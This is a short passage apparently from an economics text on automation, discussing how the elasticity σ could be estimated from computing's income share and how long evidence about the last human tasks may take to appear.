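The value of σ is harder to establish. Economists would need to measure separately how many tasks computers take over and how cheap computing becomes, since both affect the share of income paid for computing. Evidence about the last human tasks will come even later, perhaps not for 75 years if automation follows the private-business path.
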